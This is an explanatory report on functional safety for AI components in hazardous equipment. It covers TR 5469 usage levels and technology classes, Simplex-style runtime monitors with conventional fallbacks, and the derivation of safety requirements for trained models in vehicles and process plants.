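An A2 component can matter a great deal even though it never operates the valve. TR 5469 notes that the assessment of a diagnostic may depend on whether functional safety relies on it or it is one minor contributor among many. If a design needs the model to reach the required share of harmless or detected failures, its SIL claim depends on the model.

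The boundary between B1 and B2 is less clear, since the only example TR 5469 gives for either is an offline support tool. Plausibly, a B1 tool determines what the finished function does, while a B2 tool only helps the people who determine it. Neither tool runs while the vessel is operating, so any mistake the AI made becomes an ordinary systematic failure in the controller, which reviewers can look for in the code.

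Level D does not require separate hardware. TR 5469 gives examples of software barriers, such as a sandbox and a hypervisor, that confine a program to its own share of a computer. A model could therefore run on the same processor as a safety function if the designers can show that the model cannot take memory or computing time from the function or alter its data.

None of these levels indicates how dependably the function must work. A model that stops a packaging machine and one that stops a train are both at A1, although a failure of the second could kill far more people. The German occupational safety body KAN objected to this in a comment on a draft. According to KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, the usage levels reflect the possible influence on the safety function but not the risk of the whole system and its application. The objection is correct, but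 the omission is a serious defect only if someone uses the level in place of a SIL, which still has to come from the hazard analysis.

### Three classes of technology

Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. TR 5469 gives the example of simple linear functions whose parameters an engineer sets by hand. A model with learned parameters can also qualify if people can analyse and verify them afterwards. For instance, a learned straight-line relation between gas temperature and pressure has only two coefficients, which an engineer can check against physics.

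Class II covers AI for which existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. To help engineers find these methods, TR 5469 divides the making of an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from it, and processing inputs to produce outputs. For each stage, engineers choose the properties they need, then methods for achieving them and criteria for accepting the result. Egawa and Mariani list questions that engineers have to answer in this process, such as what counts as a "correct" output and how to tell when verification is complete.

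AI falls into Class III if engineers cannot develop and review it under the existing standards and no known methods would give it the properties it needs.

One product usually contains elements of several classes. The libraries that carry out a neural network's arithmetic are ordinary C++ code, which engineers can review under IEC 61508, so they are in class I. The deep learning model that uses them is more likely to be in class II or III. A certificate for the libraries or the chip they run on therefore doesn't cover the model, which is the hardest part to assess.

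The class of a type of model can also vary by application and change over time. Engineers select the required properties case by case, and the extra methods work better in some applications than in others. A network that checks whether a valve handle is open or closed under fixed lighting might reach class II, while a similar network that must recognise any obstacle on a railway might not. New verification methods could move a technology from class III to class II.

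TR 5469 combines the two scales in a table, which amounts to this:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Existing risk reduction concepts apply | Existing concepts apply, with additional requirements chosen for the usage level | No sufficient set of properties and methods was known at publication | During development only |
| D | Existing risk reduction concepts apply | Same as class I | Same as class I | May continue in operation |

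At level D, the table accepts even a class III model that keeps learning, because the model cannot affect the safety function. At every other level, it currently offers no way to use a class III component. For class II components, it calls only for "an appropriate set of requirements", which designers have to assemble from the existing standards and the later chapters of TR 5469. The table also doesn't distinguish between SILs, so it treats a class II model at level A1 the same way in a SIL 1 function, where it may be defensible, as in a SIL 4 function, where it may be impossible to justify.

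### Why level C matters

Level C is easy to overlook because the safety function itself contains no AI. TR 5469 gives the example of an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. At the pressure vessel, the less reliable AI controller raised the demand rate, which moved the shutdown function's target from SIL 2 to SIL 3 even though the function itself was unchanged.

A note in TR 5469 also puts at level C any AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. The second condition limits how much credit a company can take for the AI's risk reduction. Suppose a model warns operators early and so halves the number of demands on the shutdown function. If engineers designed the function for the original number, a failure of the model removes only some extra margin. If they used the halved number to justify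 a cheaper function, the model is in effect part of a layer of protection, and the note no longer applies because keeping the risk acceptable depends on the model.

AI that advises people raises the same problem. TR 5469 places systems that help a human supervisor at level C or D, and gives the example of a simulator that shows the likely outcome of each decision. But under IEC 61508, an operator's critical actions belong to the safety-related system. If a shutdown depends on an operator pressing a button, and the operator relies on a model to know when to press it, it is hard to argue that the model is outside the safety function.

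Human supervision may also increase risk. TR 5469 describes a driver who has not noticed black ice and takes over from an automated car because its cautious driving seems unnecessary.

Read literally, the combined table offers no recognised method for a class III model even in ordinary process control, because that use is level C. Yet the scope of TR 5469 includes conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. Engineers can avoid this problem by giving the model no credit. They assume that it fails often, design the conventional safety function for that many demands, and make sure that the model cannot interfere with the function in any other way.

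### An adviser beside an emergency shutdown

A design from October 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate level C from level D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) proposes an AI system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. Hydrogen burns in air at concentrations between 4% and 75%. If it leaks into the closed space around the ship's tank connection and one sensor, or a vote among several, indicates a concentration above 4%, a conventional emergency shutdown system closes the valves and stops the pumps.

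A shutdown is expensive and disruptive, so the researchers want operators to have early warning of danger. Seven small neural networks estimate the size of the leak from the first ten seconds of readings. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then forecasts the concentration throughout the space, with a range of uncertainty. If the forecast approaches 4%, the display shows recommended measures such as slower fuelling, ventilation or water sprinklers, and the operator decides whether to act.

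Flehmig and colleagues classify the AI system as level D, "based on our interpretation" of TR 5469. To support that claim, the designers had to establish several things:

- The shutdown system meets its integrity target by itself. In the design it has dedicated sensors, a conventional logic controller and its own valves, and it trips automatically whatever the forecast.
- The AI cannot disturb it. The AI receives copies of the shutdown system's sensor readings, so the copying must not delay or corrupt the originals.
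- The AI cannot operate anything. Its output goes to a display, and people trigger the preventive measures by hand.
- What people do with the advice does not weaken the shutdown function.

The architecture addresses the first three, at least in principle. The fourth is more doubtful because the forecasts are least reliable for the largest leaks. The neural networks severely underestimated leaks above 1 gram per second, for which they had little training data. On the test data, the complete system's hydrogen forecasts were off by about 2.5 percentage points on average, more than half the 4% limit. The data came from 22 laboratory releases and ten simulations in a simple channel 5.8 metres long, and the researchers call the work a proof of concept.

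An operator who trusts a reassuring forecast may wait before slowing the transfer or pressing the manual shutdown button. The automatic shutdown would still act at 4%, but it might have to act in cases that an operator without the forecast would have prevented. Preventive measures could also have side effects. For example, ventilation changes where the gas collects, so the designers would need to show that the shutdown sensors still detect it in time.

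A simpler objection to level D is that TR 5469's wording for level C fits the system better. The system is meant to avoid shutdowns, so if it works, it lowers the demand rate on the safety function, which is almost exactly the example TR 5469 gives for level C. Flehmig and colleagues can reply that a failed forecast is harmless because the shutdown system is strong enough without the AI. This is a good safety argument, provided that nobody has reduced the shutdown system's target in expectation of fewer demands, but TR 5469 also assigns level C to additional risk reduction whose failure is not critical.

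At level D, the technology class does not matter and the models may keep learning in operation. The researchers mention this as an advantage, although they left updating out of this design. At level C, the models would have to stay fixed after development, and the designers would have to show that the models belong to class I or II. That might be possible for the Gaussian process, since engineers can inspect the 12 terms and 45 adjustable parameters of its final structure before deployment, but the neural networks would need more work.

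Two safeguards around the AI still need to be built, an input guard that rejects damaged sensor data and a monitor that flags situations unlike the training data. Either could miss a wrong reading that looks plausible. The company could not count the operator's response to the forecast as an independent layer of protection, because the forecast and the shutdown system use the same sensors.

### When a component rated QM causes a hazard

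The usage levels depend on someone having already identified the safety functions correctly, which is doubtful for some AI components in cars. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that car makers often exclude components rated QM from further safety analysis, although an AI perception component with that rating can still cause an accident.

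The worked example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. An AI perception component decides whether the car is on a suitable road. In the example, the car is on a similar road close to a motorway. The component wrongly places it on the motorway, the car offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object. A gap in what the model learned is enough to cause this accident without any part breaking.

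Under ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, the engineers rated this event S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which gives QM. Under ISO 21448, which deals with functional insufficiencies, they kept S2 and C2. Because both ratings are above zero, that standard requires an assessment of the remaining risk. Exposure does not affect this decision, so the engineers cannot exclude the hazard at this stage just because the situation is rare.

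Abbaspour and colleagues then assumed, for illustration, that the remaining risk was too high. They derived nine requirements for the component, including that it must combine at least three kinds of sensing and classify at least 99% of situations correctly, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds.

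They also suggest comparing the results with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per thousand kilometres, so to meet the target, no more than one in a thousand could lead to an undesired event. Many would be harmless because the car would just fail to offer the feature on a suitable road, but the driver and other safeguards would have to prevent nearly all the rest from leading to undesired events.

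The example shows how a hazard can escape a QM rating, but not how often this happens, because the engineers constructed the scenario and did not measure its risk. It does help locate the mistake, which is mostly in how people apply the classification. A QM rating under ISO 26262 concerns only malfunctions. Dropping the component from the ISO 21448 analysis because of that rating is a misreading, since the component can still cause harm when it works as designed.

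The rating is also fragile, because its three digits add up to 6, one short of ASIL A. Controllability is the most questionable of the three. C2 implies that at least 90% of drivers could avoid the harm, and the analysis treats the event as not relevant to safety because the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. But a driver can be responsible for avoiding an accident without being able to avoid it, and Abbaspour and colleagues point out that drivers may not know the conditions for safe activation. If fewer than 90% could avoid the harm, controllability would be C3 and the event would be ASIL A.

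A perception component may also serve several features. The same low-level perception that checks the road type can supply automatic emergency braking and lane keeping. The component inherits the highest grade that any of these features requires, so it may still need a higher grade than QM when one of them is rated QM.

Some of the fault does lie in the classifications, because they rely on the hazard analysis to list the safety functions correctly. In TR 5469, the usage level depends on whether the AI is part of a safety function. If the hazard analysis has never named "prevent hands-off driving on unsuitable roads" as a safety function, the perception component cannot be part of it and would appear at level C or even D, although it alone determines whether the car offers hands-off driving. Had the analysis named that function, the component would be at A1.

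Abbaspour and colleagues want every AI perception component to go through the full ISO 21448 analysis. Where this finds a hazard, they would also apply ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles from ISO (2024). Its scope includes insufficient outputs of AI elements as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors, so it covers a model that gives a wrong answer even though nothing is broken. But it applies only to safety-related systems, so engineers must first recognise the system as safety-related. The proposal would also create a lot of work, because many features of a car can cause some injury that some drivers could not avoid. That work seems reasonable for a component that determines when a driver may let go of the wheel.

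### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that will contain requirements. According to the original proposal, the specification is needed because the general functional safety standards do not fully address AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. The proposal listed the example classification among the results of TR 5469.

The project began as a single document. According to the register of Serbia's standards institute, the committee deleted that document from its programme on 6 May 2024 and registered three parts the same day. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* will give the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples of application. A joint working group of AI specialists and functional safety specialists is writing them, according to BSI, the British standards body.

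The voting and comment period for the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. The working group can still change this early version substantially in response to comments. Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development in October 2026. Egawa and Mariani expected TR 5469 in the summer of 2023, but it appeared about half a year later, so forecasts for the series deserve some caution.

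The published descriptions show only a few changes. The series keeps the three subjects of TR 5469: AI inside a safety function, safety functions without AI that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a development tool. The third now includes using AI to verify safety functions, as well as to design and develop them. BSI's description adds general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German entry for part 1, replaces "conventional technology" with "non-AI technology", which describes more clearly what the protecting function must be.

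The German entry also says that engineers should use the document with the applicable functional safety standards. This suggests that SILs and ASILs will still come from those standards and TS 22440 will add requirements for the AI, not a new integrity scale. The published scopes do not mention usage levels or technology classes, so designers who classify a component under TR 5469 today may have to reclassify it under different rules.

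## Can conventional safety functions carry the integrity target instead of the AI?

Conventional safety functions can carry the whole integrity target if simple instruments can detect the danger and the equipment can reach a safe state in time. The gas-filled vessel meets both conditions, because a sensor measures the pressure directly and closing one valve stops it from rising. A car on an open road may meet neither condition. For example, the danger could be a child stepping out between parked vans, and the component that recognises the child is usually a trained model.

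Winther and Fredriksen (2025), of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, make the strongest case for relying on conventional safety functions. In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, they distinguish between making an AI component safe and using it safely, and they think research focuses too heavily on making the component safe.

### The case for keeping AI outside

AI is software, so an AI component that performs a safety function needs as much assurance as any other software in that role. Testing alone cannot provide it, so engineers also need to understand or control the model's inner workings to some degree. Winther and Fredriksen see three ways to do this, each of which limits what the AI can do. Designers can choose a technique they know how to analyse, which makes machine learning difficult to use. They can constrain the training with rules, but then have to show that the rules are complete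 and that the model follows them. Or they can check every output during operation and discard any that the rules do not allow, including outputs that are better than anything a conventional algorithm would produce.

Most people who want AI in hazardous equipment want it for something other than safety, such as lower energy use or a smoother ride. If a separate layer provides safety, the AI model can be as complex as its designers like. Reactor trip systems and railway signals that turn to "stop" after a fault have long served as such layers. According to *GURU* (2026), a proposal for automating critical engineering and operations work, the United States nuclear regulator also expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles.

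### An AI controller beside an independent safety function

Winther and Fredriksen's preferred design starts with a plant that already has good control logic and a separate, verified safety function. The designers add an AI controller and a runtime monitor that tracks the AI's effect on the equipment. In every control cycle, the monitor selects either the AI or the existing control logic to command the equipment in the next cycle. The safety function remains unchanged.

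At the vessel, a bad command from the AI would make the pressure rise. The monitor would return control to the older logic, and if that came too late, the shutdown function would close the valve. The AI's error would interrupt production but not burst the vessel, so it is mainly a reliability problem, which usually needs much less rigorous evidence than a safety problem. A company can count unwanted shutdowns for a few months and remove the AI if there are too many, but it cannot test safety by counting bursts. The AI can even keep learning in operation, because the safety argument does not depend on its behaviour.

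Winther and Fredriksen conclude that the only addition the safety argument needs is evidence that the AI and the monitor cannot affect the safety function. This evidence has to cover the demand rate as well, because the vessel's AI controller raised it without interfering with the shutdown function. That effect on the demand rate also rules out usage level D. If the company relies on the monitor to keep demands down, it needs evidence of how many of the AI's failures the monitor catches. The monitor is purely a reliability device only if the shutdown function is good enough without it.

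The separate layer also has to stay in service. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) recounts that the car's sensors detected her, but the system kept changing how it classified her during the last five seconds. Volvo, the manufacturer, had fitted its own automatic braking, but it was off in favour of Uber's system, which did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision.

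### An AI controller with only a monitor and a fallback

Some equipment has no separate safety function, because the control logic itself keeps it safe. If designers add AI to such equipment, the monitor and the older logic together have to provide the safety. Winther and Fredriksen list three claims that the designers must then support:

1. The monitor detects that the system is outside defined bounds and transfers control before the system becomes unsafe.
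2. The older control logic can avoid an unsafe state once it has control.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the older logic fail.

The third claim is the usual argument for independence, which engineers already make when a safety function shares hardware with something else. The second is harder to support than it looks, because the older logic's record, however long and good, comes from normal operation. As a fallback, the logic takes over only near the limits, in states that the AI has produced and that the logic may never have handled.

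The first claim depends on how quickly the equipment can change state, which Winther and Fredriksen call the key question for this design. They consider the design workable in many situations but prefer an independent safety function where one exists.

The integrity target now applies to the monitor, the older logic and the valve, which form the safety-related system. If the AI needs correcting more than once a year, the target is an hourly failure rate.

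### How the Simplex architecture works

The design with a monitor and a fallback is a form of the Simplex architecture, described by the computer scientist Lui Sha in 2001. Engineers first proposed it as a safe way to try out new controllers on critical equipment. The broader term is runtime assurance, and *GURU* cites applications in aircraft flight control and spacecraft. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe how its parts work together:

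1. An untrusted controller, here the AI, normally runs the equipment.
2. A monitor repeatedly reads the state of the equipment.
3. A switching rule compares that state with the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the equipment safe.
4. If the equipment is about to leave the region, a simple, trusted fallback takes control and brings it to a safe state.
5. The monitor may return control to the AI once it is safe to do so.

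The limit in the switching rule has to allow for the time the fallback needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the vessel must stay below 10 bar and its pressure can rise by at most 0.05 bar a second. The monitor takes a reading every second, and the fallback needs up to 4 seconds to stop the rise. The pressure could therefore rise by 0.25 bar in the 5 seconds after the last acceptable reading, so the monitor has to switch at 9.75 bar. In a much smaller vessel, where the pressure can rise by 1 bar a second, the monitor has to switch at 5 bar, which halves the AI's working range. Sensor errors and computing delays make the required margin wider.

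The fallback has to keep the system safe, but it does not have to do the AI's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. A delivery robot's fallback might only be able to stop, which is enough if the robot is safe when stationary.

Engineers can calculate the recoverable region if the equipment and the fallback are simple, as Nesti and colleagues did for a pendulum that a motor-driven arm balances upright. Reachability analysis instead estimates every state that could follow from the present one, but it can take too much computing power to run in real time. For a small wheeled rover with a camera and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), Nesti and colleagues used a safety envelope, a set of limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles. In their experiments on both machines,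 the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned component.

Repeated switching between controllers can make equipment unstable, so designers may set a stricter limit for returning control to the AI than for taking it away. Timing is another problem, because neural networks tend to run on hardware and operating systems with unpredictable delays. Nesti and colleagues therefore put the AI and the safety-critical software in separate domains of one chip, and their monitor can also switch to the fallback when the AI's output is late.

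A monitor enforces only the conditions its designers wrote into it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that runtime assurance in automated driving has concentrated on avoiding collisions, staying on drivable ground and checking that the next manoeuvre is feasible, with less attention to requirements such as keeping the vehicle out of restricted areas.

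### Checking commands or checking the equipment

A monitor can check the AI's commands before they take effect, or it can check the state of the equipment. Winther and Fredriksen point out that many systems change slowly enough for a monitor to wait to see a command's effect. Checking the state gives the AI more freedom, since an unusual command is acceptable if, for example, the pressure stays within limits. Checking commands is safer for a robot arm beside a worker, because one wrong movement could injure the worker before the monitor detects a change of state. But the AI can then do only what the checking rules allow.

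Both kinds of monitor must be able to block the AI. For adaptive controllers, such as the neural networks that NASA tested on aircraft, Ladkin argues that any safety function has to act between the controller and the actuators.

Checking commands one at a time gives less protection if the AI can try again after a rejection. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a check that wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe commands. If every proposed command is unsafe and the check's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of the first 10 proposals is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, and for 50 proposals it is 0.92. This can happen without a malicious AI, because many planners routinely generate several candidates and use the first one that passes.

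The remedy is for the monitor to work out a complete set of acceptable commands from its own observations, without reference to what the AI proposes, and to accept only commands from that set. Wan and colleagues prove that the chance of executing an unsafe command then cannot exceed the chance that the set contains one, however bad the AI is. Over a period of operation, the probability of an accident is at most

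Σ αₜ + η

where αₜ is the chance that the set is wrong at step t, and η is the chance that the safety argument for the fallback is wrong. The proof requires that the AI has no other route to the actuators. Under these conditions, developers can retrain or replace the model without repeating the safety argument, which is a large advantage for components that change every few months.

However, a monitor that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so keeping the sum of αₜ below 10⁻⁷ an hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, would require an average αₜ below about 3 × 10⁻¹². No statistical test of individual steps could support a figure that small. Wan and colleagues suggest calculating the set by fixed rules, so that the only statistical error is in estimating the state of the equipment, and limiting that error over the whole period rather than step by step.

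### When the monitor has to see what the AI sees

Winther and Fredriksen illustrate their argument with a car that uses cameras and AI for four features: adaptive cruise control, blind-spot warnings, lane assistance and collision avoidance. They regard only lane assistance and collision avoidance as safety functions, and suggest that neither needs AI. A car could follow a cable buried in the road, as simple robots follow a painted line, and could avoid collisions with lidar or radar and a few fixed rules.

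The cable would suit a shuttle on a fixed route. On open roads, someone would have to bury one in every lane, and it would not guide a car around roadworks or a broken-down lorry.

Lidar with fixed rules is more promising. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a conventional lidar program checks for obstacles that the AI has missed and brakes the car to a stop if it finds one. The program provably detects any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. The car must therefore drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain.

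Suppose, with invented values, that k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres. The program is then certain to detect an object half a metre high at 40 metres. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from about 69 km/h. For an object 30 centimetres high, the distance falls to 20 metres and the speed to about 46 km/h. The car is therefore guaranteed to stop in time only if it stays within these speeds, and 46 km/h would be dangerous on a motorway.

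The guarantee also covers only stationary obstacles and, by extension, those moving away from the car. It does not cover a child running into the road. The program cannot tell what an object is, so a harmless object that is large enough stops the car just as a person would.

Winther and Fredriksen call their example simplified and accept that AI may be the only realistic option for some tasks, including autonomous driving. If engineers cannot assure the AI for such a task, they are "stuck". The example works best for a car with an attentive driver, where AI can improve comfort features without being responsible for safety.

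Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for Britain's nuclear regulator, argues that conventional software is unlikely to be able to determine the correct output of an AI component for every input. If it could, engineers would use it instead of the AI. The approach therefore fails for such tasks. A conventional fallback is often unavailable for the same reason, so control is likely to pass to a human.

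This argument does not hold for the vessel, because the monitor there needs to know only whether the pressure is close to its limit, not the best position of the valve. It does hold for a model that decides whether a railway track is clear, since the monitor would also have to determine whether the track is clear. Whether a conventional layer can carry the target therefore depends on whether engineers can measure the danger without solving the AI's task.

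Wan and colleagues put a number on the difficulty. Suppose that a clear road and a road with a dark object on it call for different decisions but produce similar sensor signals. For any monitor,

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

Here ᾱ is the chance of allowing an unsafe action, β is the share of safe situations in which the monitor may intervene, and δ measures how well the signals distinguish safe from unsafe situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If δ is 0 and the monitor may stop the car on only 1% of clear roads, it will miss the object at least 99% of the time. Even with a δ of 0.9, it will still miss it at least 9% of the time, a PFD barely within SIL 1. Better sensors can lower this minimum miss rate by raising δ, but cleverer rules cannot.

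### How a monitor restricts the AI

Adelard describes three kinds of monitor for cases where engineers cannot check whether an output is correct. Environment monitors check that the AI is working in the conditions it was designed for. Health monitors examine the AI's internal state or the confidence level it outputs, and behaviour monitors keep its outputs within fixed bounds.

Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs and the model's own confidence values provide weak support for an integrity target. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such monitors because they usually depend on the same training data as the AI. A confidence value is at best an approximation, and engineers should not treat it as a probability in reliability calculations.

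Behaviour monitors offer firmer guarantees but restrict what the AI can usefully do. Adelard distinguishes the region where the system is safe from the region where the AI is effective, and the equipment should operate where they overlap. Simple, tight bounds are easy to verify but exclude many of the unusual solutions that made AI attractive. In the small vessel, for example, an AI controller that saves energy by running at 7 bar would be useless, because the monitor would take over at 5 bar.

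Some applications avoid much of this conflict because their solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, an AI system can propose a sequence of valve movements that engineers test on a simulation of the plant before anyone uses it. Adelard notes that such a system may be justifiable even if most of its proposals fail. Physical limits can also replace a monitor, for example when a robot operates inside an enclosure where none of its movements can hurt anyone.

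### A monitor that looks for inconsistency

Even if no conventional program can find a pedestrian, a monitor can check whether the AI's results are consistent over time. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) built such a monitor for a neural network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. Their system, the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME), translates a written safety rule into mathematical logic and generates a small monitoring program from it. The rule was that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead must be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the frames.

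The researchers ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. In the difficult scenarios, the network violated the safety requirement without warning in 31 runs. The monitor detected 29 of these failures (93.5%). In one of these, a low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the monitor detected that a nearby pedestrian had disappeared from the results. It raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much computing time as the network.

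These are encouraging results for such a cheap program, but they do not show that it could carry an integrity target:

- With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%. Missing 6.5% of failures would correspond to SIL 1, and missing 21% would not reach any SIL.
- Yang and Wang identified the network's failures with the same rule that the monitor checks, so the test says little about dangers that the rule does not describe.
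- The rule applies only after the network has classified something as a pedestrian. It cannot reveal a person whom the network never recognised.

The two missed failures illustrate the last problem. In both, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never receive such a label. The monitor can check this rule in a simulator, where it can look up which objects are real pedestrians. On a road, it would need another way to recognise them, which is the original problem.

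They also suggest splitting an ASIL D requirement between the AI and a monitor verified to a lower grade, such as ASIL B. ASIL decomposition would then require the AI to meet ASIL B too, and each component would have to fulfil the requirement on its own. But the monitor cannot detect pedestrians by itself, and there is no evidence that the AI meets ASIL B.

### Letting the safety layer use the AI's results

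Perception Simplex brakes for anything nearby that the AI has missed, including obstacles in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex is designed to reduce this unnecessary braking by passing information both ways between the AI and the conventional safety layer.

In one direction, the safety layer sends the AI the constraint its plan violates, and the AI plans again. If the new plan also fails the check, the safety layer brakes. By the first theorem, the resulting action is always safe under three assumptions: the check never accepts an unsafe action, the safety layer always has a safe action that leads to another recoverable state, and the layer is operating in the conditions for which its designers verified it. The proof goes through the possible outcomes. The car follows either plan only if it has passed the check, and otherwise it takes the action that is assumed to be safe. A second attempt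 does not add the risk that Wan and colleagues describe, because the check is assumed never to accept an unsafe action.

The safety layer, in turn, uses the AI's lane detection. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest. Safety engineers normally don't allow a safety layer to rely on unverified AI, so Bansal and colleagues examine when this reliance might be acceptable.

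The second theorem states that the original guarantee still holds if the AI's obstacle detection fails but its lane detection works, provided that neither function depends on the other. Another theorem bars the safety layer from using any AI function that feeds the obstacle detector, because a single fault could then cause errors in both the detector and the safety layer.

If lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, the new design is riskier than Perception Simplex. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault causes a system failure, f₂ the same chance for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. The failure probabilities are:

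- Perception Simplex: f₁
- Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃
- AI alone: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

With invented values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, these come to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

Bansal and colleagues exclude this double failure from their guarantee, but it may not be rare. They call two functions independent if neither passes information to the other, even when both use the same camera and lidar. Low sun could therefore disable both functions at once, a common-cause failure that the definition does not rule out. In their main tests, both functions came from one neural network.

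A lane detector that determines whether the safety layer brakes is part of the safety function, so it would need evidence similar to that required for the brakes. One argument for assuming correct lane detection is that it resembles assuming that the brakes work, since a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. But engineers qualify brakes for an integrity target of their own.

The main tests used a simulated road in daylight with no traffic and one parked obstacle. To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road. They ran each design ten times in each scenario.

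| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: runs that completed the route |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex, using lane detection | 0 | 7 |

The AI in these tests could not accept constraints from the safety layer, so the researchers tested replanning separately in another simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has yet tested both directions together in one vehicle. The tests also assumed perfect sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lane detection, so they are much stronger evidence of fewer needless stops than of any integrity level.

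### What a needless stop costs

Needless stops can outnumber justified ones because dangerous AI errors are rare. Suppose a model makes one dangerous error in 10,000 hours and its monitor raises one false alarm in 100 hours. The equipment then stops needlessly 100 times for every stop that prevents harm. FAME raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but its true rate could still be as high as 3.6% per scenario, which would make a car undriveable.

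In a factory, the drawback of putting safeguards around an AI is mostly lost production. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture that the German research institute developed for the Japanese company Hitachi. A simulated robot arm learned by trial and error to move a workpiece while a person entered its workspace in various ways. The researchers surrounded the learned planner with protective and monitoring measures and ran 10,000 scenarios. Every measure increased the share of scenarios that ended safely, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. But in some scenarios the safeguards intervened when the AI would have finished the task safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS judged the resulting loss of productivity acceptable.

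That judgement depends on the robot being safe when it stops. Yang and Wang warn that sudden braking on a clear motorway can itself be hazardous, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. In these cases the fallback has to keep controlling the vehicle as it moves, perhaps for several minutes and among other traffic. This requires more sensors and more complex software than only closing a valve, and designers have to qualify all of it to the integrity target they wanted to avoid applying to the AI.

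## How does a safety requirement become a requirement on a trained model?

When no conventional layer can detect the danger, a trained model has to perform part of the safety function, and its developers need requirements they can train and test it against. Engineers have to derive those requirements from the safety goal in steps, because a goal such as "stop at every stop sign" and its ASIL do not specify how many images the model may get wrong or what weather the training images must show. Each step depends on assumptions about the road, the vehicle and the rest of the system.

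### From a stop sign to a data set

ISO/PAS 8800 sets out the steps for road vehicles. Engineers still apply ISO 26262 to random hardware failures and ordinary systematic faults. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for the AI system, which consists of the model and the processing immediately before and after it. The scope published by BSI covers series-production vehicles except mopeds. It concentrates on machine learning without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks.

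Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, follows one requirement through these steps. The example is a self-driving vehicle whose camera sends images to a model that finds and labels road signs. The first three rows of the table fill in details that Hawkins leaves general, and the ASIL is invented.

| Step | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car drives past a stop sign and hits crossing traffic |
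| Safety goal | The car stops at every stop sign on its path (S3, E3 and C3, so ASIL C) |
| Function | Detect the sign in time, decide to stop, and brake |
| AI system | Detect the sign in 95% of frames in which it is within 80 metres; avoid detecting signs that are not there; locate each sign to within 1.2 metres |
| Model | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 under all specified conditions |
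| Data set | Images like those from the vehicle's camera, only signs used in the UK, accurate boxes around them, equal numbers of each sign, and every viable combination of conditions |

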